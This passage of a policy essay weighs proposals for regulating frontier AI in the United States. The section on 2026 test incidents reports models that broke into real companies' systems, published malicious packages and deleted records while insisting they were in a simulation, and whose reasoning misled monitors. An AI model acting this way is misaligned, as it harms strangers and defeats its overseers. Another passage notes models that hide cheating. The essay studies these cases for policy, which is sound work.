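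The idea has support in the industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on a body that could limit access to dangerous models.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that Congress should create a new expert agency. It gives a recent example of the government having to improvise with old laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. These events count against the argument that existing law is preferable because it is predictable.

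The agency Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and personal data protection. They think laws covering a few frontier developers may be necessary but won't be enough, because AI depends on cloud computing, app stores and data markets that Congress never properly regulated. The agency would therefore regulate much more than frontier models. This breadth also makes it the hardest of these ideas to judge, since nearly everything would depend on the statutes Congress gave it to enforce.

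The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary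 calls "the corporate death penalty". Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors had said that existing models could do this, so Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw models already in use. People who want a pause may not mind, but the new department would have few advanced models left to approve unless developers could remove the forbidden traits.

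| Proposal | What it would require | Who would enforce it | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Confidential disclosure, with no compulsory tests | A government registry, with help from business customers | Could suspend a model's registration |
| Industry-funded standards body | Testing for up to 30 days before release | The body itself, under federal oversight | None at first; later, a model would have to pass |
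| New expert agency | Safety testing and transparency, plus rules on competition and data | The agency | Depends on the statute |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI | A new cabinet department, with criminal penalties | Approval before deployment |

### Whether an industry body can work without a statute

Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA is a poor model for a standalone body. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, and federal courts have tied its legitimacy to the SEC's supervision of its work. Even so, Better Markets, an advocacy group they quote, finds "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately.

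In partial reply, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that a similar body for AI could work if it reported to the SEC and its designers dealt with conflicts of interest from the start. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which damaged public trust. The paper would therefore let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the process that decides what "safe" means. It also calls for guaranteed access to models, because companies can currently decide release by release what outside testers see.

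Hassabis does ask for federal oversight, so the objection doesn't defeat his plan, but it does show that the plan is incomplete. A voluntary body could start work immediately, but one that could keep a model off the American market would need legal authority, and Hassabis doesn't say which law would supply it. Britain's AI Security Institute shows the limits of a voluntary body. It tests frontier models, but Ritchie points out that it can't compel a company to cooperate or to fix the problems it finds.

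### Whether licensing would protect the largest firms

Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, concede that regulation can strengthen companies that already dominate a market, and say that its designers should resist this. Their affiliations give readers some reason to press them on the risk. Carpenter's analysis adds to the concern. Approval regulation is easier to run when there are few producers, so an agency might come to prefer an industry of five large companies, which it could keep track of, to one of fifty.

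Rules aimed only at frontier models would spare most startups, and Hassabis's plan exempts models below the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply. Not all large companies expect to gain from regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, privately told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

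An exemption doesn't help a small company once it builds a frontier model. Its first such model would face the same review as Google's, but the company would have less money to survive a delay and no experience of the process. A subsidy could cover some of that cost. The agency Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would also be responsible for encouraging competition, so it would have reason to check whether its own safety rules were keeping such companies out.

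## The case for a small set of new duties on the largest developers

The middle position leaves most uses of AI to existing law and puts a few new duties on the companies that develop frontier models. A health regulator can deal with a hospital whose AI misreads scans, but it has no authority over how a developer guards an unreleased model against theft. Supporters want new law mainly to fill gaps of that kind.

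Supporters of these duties still expect existing regulators to do most of the regulating. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it at the frontier, and that developers can't be expected to manage it alone. The harder task is to identify the problems existing regulators miss.

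### How general-purpose models strain older rules

Wang and colleagues identify four differences between general-purpose models and task-specific systems that affect how governments should regulate them.

Wang and colleagues' main reason for not regulating the model itself is its generality. Systems that score loans and systems that screen tenants both make decisions about people, so they raise similar worries about fairness and privacy. Legislators can write one rule for both, as Colorado did in 2024 for "high-risk" systems in many industries. The uses of a general-purpose model have too little in common for a single rule to work as well, and Wang and colleagues expect rules that cover them all to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

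Evaluation is also harder, and even a good test of the model leaves out the fine-tuning, prompts and habits of the people who will use it. Wang and colleagues therefore criticize SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have made developers assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harm". They doubt that anyone can judge this without knowing how people will use the model. Their doubt seems less justified for abilities that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, because a tester can find out whether a model gives expert help with a weapon without knowing who will ask.

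General-purpose models also raise legal problems, such as libel and voice cloning, that task-specific systems like loan scorers mostly didn't. Copyright, defamation, fraud and weapons control each have their own law and experts, who treat risk differently. Copyright lawyers have spent decades refining tests of fair use, while officials who control biological weapons act before they have proof of danger. Wang and colleagues think a single AI statute would oversimplify these fields and overlook their experts.

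Finally, it is hard to decide who is responsible when many companies contribute to the finished product. Courts generally hold a company liable only for harm it could have foreseen, which is why telephone makers don't pay for crimes planned by phone. Under American law, a supplier of parts is liable if its part was defective, if building the part into the product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in that work. The rule depends on a court being able to tell the part from the product. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court would have to reconstruct who altered what, which would make the lawsuit longer and more expensive.

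Wang and colleagues don't conclude that the original developers should escape responsibility. These developers are few, they control the core of the system, and everyone who builds on their models depends on them.

### When a rule about the technology is justified

A government could respond to these differences by regulating the technology directly. Officials can measure a technical property more easily than a social consequence, and they can step in before anyone is hurt. But rules based on a technical property miss dangerous systems that lack it and cover harmless ones that have it. A limit on computing power, for example, might cover a climate model and miss a small system that spreads misinformation.

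Wang and colleagues would therefore allow technology-specific rules only as a last resort, when three conditions hold:

- Technology-neutral rules are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology or the way it is configured.
- The benefits of the rule exceed the harm it does.

Nuclear power illustrates the requirement that a general law be impractical. Contamination from a meltdown lasts so long that a general law against causing damage would come too late, so governments control access to nuclear material and write safety rules for each kind of facility. Wang and colleagues illustrate attribution with AI-generated sexual images of real people. The harm is well documented, and a user can inflict it cheaply, immediately and on a large scale. A law could punish the people who make these images and also require image generators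 to filter them out, although users have so far found ways around the filters. Their example of weighing benefits against harms is facial recognition, which some state and local governments have banned.

Hardly anyone proposes a rule they expect to do more harm than good, so comparing benefits and harms rules out little until someone estimates both. The attribution condition rules out much more. If a criminal uses a frontier model to write the sort of scam email people have always written by hand, the model may have made the crime easier, but it isn't obvious that a rule about models would address the cause.

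Wang and colleagues accept that catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make biological weapons, can justify technology-specific rules. On this point they nearly agree with Anderljung and colleagues. Wang and colleagues add that legislators should be able to change the criterion for extra scrutiny as evidence arrives, not just raise or lower a numerical threshold.

### Tracing the steps to a harm

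Wang and colleagues suggest following a harm from the first intention to the final injury to find where a new rule would help. They call this sequence a "risk chain". The chain for a biological weapon begins with someone who has a malicious or reckless purpose and an idea. That person turns the idea into biological data, such as the genome of a pathogen, and then into a living organism, which they must still grow, test and release.

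The regulator first lists what makes each step difficult. These barriers include the need for scientific training, which most people lack, the biological materials and laboratory the work requires, and the time and money it takes. The regulator then asks which of these barriers existing law depends on. Biosecurity law has mostly relied on physical barriers, by controlling dangerous materials and the laboratories that hold them.

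The last step is to ask which barriers AI weakens. AI could combine several stages into one, for instance by doing the reading and experimental design that used to take a trained team. It could also find a route that uses ordinary materials instead of controlled ones, or make each stage faster and cheaper. If AI supplies only knowledge, the physical barriers probably still hold, and the government should strengthen them by screening orders for biological materials or licensing the researchers who handle the most dangerous agents. But if a government relies on secrecy, for example by asking journals to remove details of methods, AI may defeat the policy. A model that finds a route around controlled materials would be more serious still, because it would also undermine the physical controls.

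This method turns Lessig's point about rules that depend on a disappearing fact into a procedure. It also explains why someone can take the threat of biological weapons seriously and still want much of the new law to apply to laboratories and DNA suppliers. But the method assumes that someone takes the steps deliberately, so it is less helpful when the danger comes from a developer's carelessness or from a model that deceives its developer.

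### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with dangers of that kind, and they reject both the model and the use as the regulated unit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case against basing regulation on individual models with SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Just after the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, which worked through a question at length before answering it. Much of its improvement came from extra computation while it ran, which a training threshold does not count. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

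Even measuring the computing power used in training raises questions about what to count. Developers train models partly on text that other models have generated, so a regulator must decide whether to include the computing power used to generate it. Training runs fail and restart, so the regulator must also decide whether to count the failed runs. A model might keep learning after release, in which case its training would never end. A legislature could answer each of these questions, but companies would have reason to arrange their work to stay just below the threshold, and officials would have to audit them to detect this.

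A law could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous behaviour. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such behaviour. For now, most of what the public knows about the risks comes from those developers.

Some dangers, such as stolen secrets and sabotage by staff, aren't properties of a model. Others come from combining models. A company might run hundreds of models together, each too small to fall under the law. Or it might create a new risk by connecting a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology to a weaker model that has it.

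Rules about use have different faults. A model's customers can hardly detect deception that arose during training, and may themselves be deceived. Rules about use can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. It defined "decision" so loosely that a firm might have needed an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is a good argument against broad rules about use, but not against rules that apply to far fewer decisions, such as a law on lending discrimination.

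Supporters of these duties use bank regulation as their model for regulating a company. The government approves drugs one by one because drugmakers rarely do anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A frontier developer is like a bank in this respect because it keeps changing its systems and attackers keep looking for weaknesses in them.

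Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative rule for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They don't settle what those companies would have to do. The duties could be as light as regular disclosure, as heavy as the constant inspection of nuclear plants, or something in between, such as having a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

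Under this approach, the law would not have to define when an altered model counts as a new product, which is one of the difficulties Carpenter found with approval regulation. A developer could report every few months on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, and report big decisions as they arose.

Companies could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting up. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They are less confident about what happens if dangerous abilities spread to firms far behind the frontier. They would still regulate the leaders, and they recommend heavy investment in protecting infrastructure, but they admit they have no "very good answer" for the other developers. Their proposal is therefore strongest while only a few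 companies have the most dangerous abilities.

### Why ignorance favours disclosure

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that whether a government should wait until it understands a risk better depends on the kind of rule it is considering. The paper is responding to arguments for delay like that of SB 1047's opponents, who objected that the bill addressed harms nobody had observed. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do with an AI system, much as food law bans certain ingredients. A process rule governs how the developer goes about it, and the paper compares this to requiring nutrition labels. Poor understanding of a risk can justify delaying a substantive rule, but it makes a process rule more useful.

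The companies that legislators might regulate hold much of the evidence legislators are waiting for. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, and Casper and colleagues think researchers could have learned from one. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a possible defect can help the other side win a lawsuit, so a careful company may prefer that its engineers not put such concerns in writing.

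Casper and colleagues list 15 measures to counter this, including registration of models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. One measure would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would strengthen negligence law by giving judges a standard of care. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15, a government institute to study AI.

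Their argument qualifies the International Center for Law & Economics' case for waiting, because a government learns more by waiting only if somebody has to collect and share the information. Casper and colleagues perhaps underestimate the burden, which they treat as a little extra paperwork. They acknowledge that disclosure could lead to stricter rules later, but find it strange to protect a democracy from information about what it is consuming.

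The new duties may also be somewhat urgent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that today's misaligned models cheat fairly openly. Developers can train only against the cheating they detect, which mostly favours models that hide it better. If so, reports made now will contain evidence that later reports may lack.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

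States have already enacted much of this. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. All three laws apply only to large developers of frontier models, which they define mainly by training computation and revenue.

Each requires a safety framework, a document in which the developer explains how it looks for and reduces severe risks and how it protects its models from theft. Severe risks include help with making biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks with little human involvement, and loss of human control over a model. The developer must publish the framework but can leave out trade secrets. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety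 law?*, California chose disclosure over limits on what models can do because disclosure could create "the information infrastructure that future AI policy will need".

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, show where the three differ.

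| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline when someone's life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required |
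| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee who reported |

The audit is the most important difference. Without one, officials and the public must rely mainly on the developer's word that it follows its own framework. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the requirement, in New York's case after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the requirement, but CSIS warns that the law also exposes auditors to penalties, which could discourage independent researchers from doing audits.

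Whistleblowers can partly make up for a missing audit because they know what a published document leaves out. Illinois requires developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports and to give their directors and officers a summary of those reports every quarter, so senior managers would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't been told.

Two stricter proposals did not become law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but none of the three laws includes that requirement. An early version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden the release of models that posed too high a risk, but New York's legislators removed that ban.

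AEI is generally wary of regulation, but its scholar John Bailey supports mandatory transparency. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), he calls it "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A disclosure law can require a developer to say what it does about a risk without specifying which test to run, so new methods don't make the law obsolete.

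### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal statute imposed these duties. Instead, companies had signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on 29 September, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

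The companies are making commitments about how they run themselves, so the accord resembles what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. It also goes further on audits than California or New York do. But the commitments are voluntary, so breaking one is not in itself illegal. The auditors could be useful or nearly useless, depending on standards that had not been published by the start of December.

Several proposals would put duties into federal law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, with rules for frontier developers much like those in the states. The draft would also use private organizations to verify compliance, an idea that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted, and would override state laws on AI development for three years. That same month, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* made a similar request,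 asking Congress to build on the three state laws. The company calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Sponsors have introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, wrote in July that it could become the first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI. The bill would also override state law. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes much of the bill but finds a serious drafting flaw in the override, which does not depend on the new federal duties. If a court struck down the disclosure requirements, states might still be unable to enforce their own, and developers would have fewer duties than before Congress acted.

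Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI is another starting point. The prospects for any of these proposals are uncertain. In October, Baird (2026) wrote in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that Congress and the president were far from consensus on what government should do, and proposed a bipartisan commission like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 11. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

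### Whether disclosure prevents anything

People who want stricter rules object that a company can disclose a danger and release the model anyway. CSIS gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because it could find security flaws. No law required that decision, and another company might have decided differently. That June, the Commerce Department relied on export controls for power over Anthropic's models that a state disclosure law would not have given officials.

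In *Check Before Launch* (2026), Sexton calls for mandatory vetting of frontier models before release. Sexton concedes that catastrophic harm is still theoretical but says the ability to cause it already exists, especially in cyberattacks. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes keeping the published frameworks, requiring them to meet federal standards, and having government examiners check them. It would also have developers report every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research.

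Disclosure rules also fail if companies don't report, and a 72-hour deadline achieves little if a company can reasonably conclude that an event wasn't an "incident". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. OpenAI did not report it under the European Union's AI Act, perhaps because the scope of the duty is unclear. LawAI wants regulators to interpret the duty according to its purpose and to give companies more reason to report voluntarily.

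Safety work was poor before these laws took effect. CSIS cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities. The organization SaferAI rated the companies that had published safety frameworks, and the best scored 34 percent for risk management. Voluntary publication had not produced good practice. But SaferAI could rate these companies only because they had published their frameworks, and a law that makes the rest publish would expose them to the same criticism.

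Disclosure can prevent harm indirectly, by giving information to people who can act on it. A customer might choose a safer supplier, an employee might report a broken promise, or a court might treat a competitor's precautions as the standard of reasonable care. These responses could improve a company's habits over several years, but they probably wouldn't stop a dangerous release next week.

### What a patchwork of state laws costs

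Opponents of state regulation object instead to the burden it imposes. Londono calls a patchwork of laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", and some critics of SB 53 consider even that one law unduly burdensome, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how confusion could arise if two states used the same threshold for training computation but counted failed runs differently. The same model could then fall under the law in one state but not in the other.

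So far the three frontier laws have mostly avoided this, because their definitions and duties are nearly identical. A developer covered by all three can write one framework, meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and hire the auditor that Illinois requires. It pays roughly the cost of meeting the strictest requirements across the three laws, not three times the cost of a single law. Most of the patchwork consists of other AI laws. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, notes that state AI bills in 2025 typically dealt with one or two specific harms. Those bills could differ from one another in many more ways than the frontier laws do.

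The frontier laws may not stay so similar. A Michigan bill would cover cheaper models than the three existing laws do, and Massachusetts is considering one closer to California's. A single federal law would prevent such differences, but it could also remove the only binding duties that frontier developers have in the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that a federal law override state laws on frontier AI only if it meets minimum requirements, including government authority to act when private auditors fail. Even then, it would override only the state rules on the functions it took over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks.

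## Whether frontier models bring hazards that earlier software did not

How much new law frontier models need depends partly on whether they are dangerous in ways that earlier software was not. People who think they are may be making any of three claims, each of which supports a different kind of rule.

Some people who call the hazards of frontier models new mean that AI causes a kind of harm that nobody has suffered before. Legislators can't have had such a harm in mind when they wrote existing statutes, so they may have to define a new offence or duty.

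Others mean that AI makes a familiar harm cheaper or faster to cause. Breaking into a company's network is already a crime, and a second law against it would add little. If AI makes the crime cheaper, governments need more investigators and stronger defences, and perhaps a way to delay criminals' access to the best tools.

People may also mean that a model can do harm its user never asked for. Rules about this would apply to whoever builds and runs the system, and would cover how they confine and monitor the model and what they report when something goes wrong.

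### Cyberattacks are getting cheaper

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, citing a leap in its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. The think tank IAPS argued in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that policymakers should treat the model as an urgent national security risk, though it noted that models released in 2025 already had sophisticated cyber abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly described the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

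*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, collects the public evidence on how large an advance Mythos was. It distinguishes finding a weakness in software from exploiting it. An attacker has to do both, and a model may be much better at one than the other.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they were looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

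Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding weaknesses, because no available benchmark was hard enough to measure this. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organizations, which in May 2026 was 262 percent above its 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organizations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library, and the project's leader saw no evidence that the model was more advanced than the tools they already had. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain probably came more from fewer false alarms, which save human reviewers a lot of time.

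"Seven months ahead of trend" therefore describes timing. Defenders had less time to prepare than they would have expected, but they already knew this kind of attack.

Evidence from real attacks took longer to arrive. In late September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that he expected many more incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

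On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found no new weaknesses involved, and that the tools gave attackers only what a typical criminal could already get. The tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, at least for now. The agency found that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

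The NCSC attributed the low cost largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. A licence for the next frontier model wouldn't affect an open model that criminals have already downloaded. But a developer could act against illegal resale by checking who its customers are.

A fall in cost can change who gets attacked, even if the method is old. Suppose that breaking into a small firm takes $20,000 of a skilled person's time and earns the criminal $5,000. If software can do the same job for $200, the firm becomes worth attacking, along with thousands of others like it. The criminal law applies as before, but small firms can no longer rely on being unprofitable to attack. Lessig's reply to Easterbrook implies that legislators should look for this sort of change.

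AISI published a more worrying result on 1 December. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra as $168. The models also did original security research during the attacks, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations.

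The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real companies' networks. The NCSC called the result a "major step change" in what AI can do for attackers, but warned against reading the test "as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today" (quoted in KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026).

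The November finding and the December test are consistent. The NCSC described what criminals do with cheap tools, while AISI tested what the best models can do with their safeguards off. Skilled human teams already break into well-defended networks, so even the December result is best understood as a known harm that is now much cheaper to cause. That is a good reason to give defenders early access to a new model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, since the NCSC expects open models to have comparable abilities during 2027, according to KBY Technologies.

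### Models that entered real systems during tests

Software has harmed strangers by accident before. In 1988 a graduate student released a worm that disabled thousands of computers because it spread much faster than he had intended. The worm only followed instructions he had written, whereas in the incidents of 2026, models broke into real systems by steps that nobody had written for them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Martin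 notes that in most of that summer's cases the models got in by basic means, because the targets had made ordinary security mistakes.

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its September assessment covers its three incidents and a fourth that it had since discovered. All four happened during exercises, built by the same outside company, in which a model had to break into a fictional organization's computer and retrieve hidden information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

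| Model | What it did | Whether it recognized that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept asserting that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Yes, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise |
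| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Not at first; it stopped when it did |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment |

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers reran the model from particular points in the record, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were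 much more likely to recognize a real system.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they had recklessly pursued the task when doing so could hurt someone. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 was easier to restrain, and went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it.

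In each incident, a tester had asked for an attack on a fictional target, and the model harmed a real one while trying to complete the exercise. Anthropic found no sign that any model had goals of its own, worked with other models or tried to hide what it had done, and it doesn't consider this a new kind of misalignment. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a model can harm strangers while doing a task its user thought was safe, but they offer little evidence that models will turn against their developers.

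Anthropic has an obvious interest in how people understand these events, but it has published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, with access to employees and confidential records. It also reported that its pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time in a simulated version of the exercise. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30 percent of the time, though Anthropic is cautious about how far simulation results apply to the real world.

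Some of Anthropic's AI monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. This kind of failure has no close equivalent in older software, since a bug in a payroll program can't persuade the person checking it that nothing is wrong. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour when Anthropic tested them.

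Approval before release would not have prevented these incidents, which took place during the kind of testing that an approval system requires. One of the models was for internal research, so a rule about release might never have applied to it. Requiring more tests without securing the test environments could make such accidents more common. The incidents are a better argument for duties on the company as a whole, like those Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, covering how it isolates and monitors models and reports accidents.

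Those duties would also have to cover outside testers, since a government laboratory can evidently have the same kind of accident as a company. In August AISI reported that, during one of its tests, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access in that case.

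### How to tell whether models help novices with biology

The usual fear is that a frontier model could let an untrained person make a biological weapon, which only specialists could do before. Biological weapons are much older than AI, so the harm would be familiar, but many more people could cause it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. So some people do try to use models this way, but a record of disrupted attempts can't show how far they would have got, or whether they would have done as well with a search engine.

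A controlled trial can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work more than the internet alone does. Researchers randomly assign novices to two groups, give one group a model and the other only the internet, and set both the same harmless laboratory tasks. The internet-only group is essential because textbooks and published papers already contain much of what a model can explain. It also matters that participants do the laboratory work rather than only answer written questions, because someone who writes a good plan may still lack the manual skill to carry it out. A large improvement on a written test may therefore mean only a small one in the laboratory.

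Small trials can also miss a serious effect. Suppose 5 percent of novices can complete a difficult task without help, and a model doubles this to 10 percent. With 75 people in each group, researchers would expect about four successes without the model and seven or eight with it. Chance alone often produces a gap that size, so they would probably report no significant difference. A trial can also take many months to run and publish, so its result may not apply to newer models.

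The results of such trials should affect which rule a government chooses. If models improve people's written plans but not their laboratory work, that favours the physical controls that Wang and colleagues discuss. If models help novices do the laboratory work, the case for restricting the models too is stronger.

### Why rapid progress isn't a difference in kind

Supporters of a separate regime often point out how quickly models are improving. Some of the most striking data come from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen. For a passage of *N* words or word fragments, the loss is

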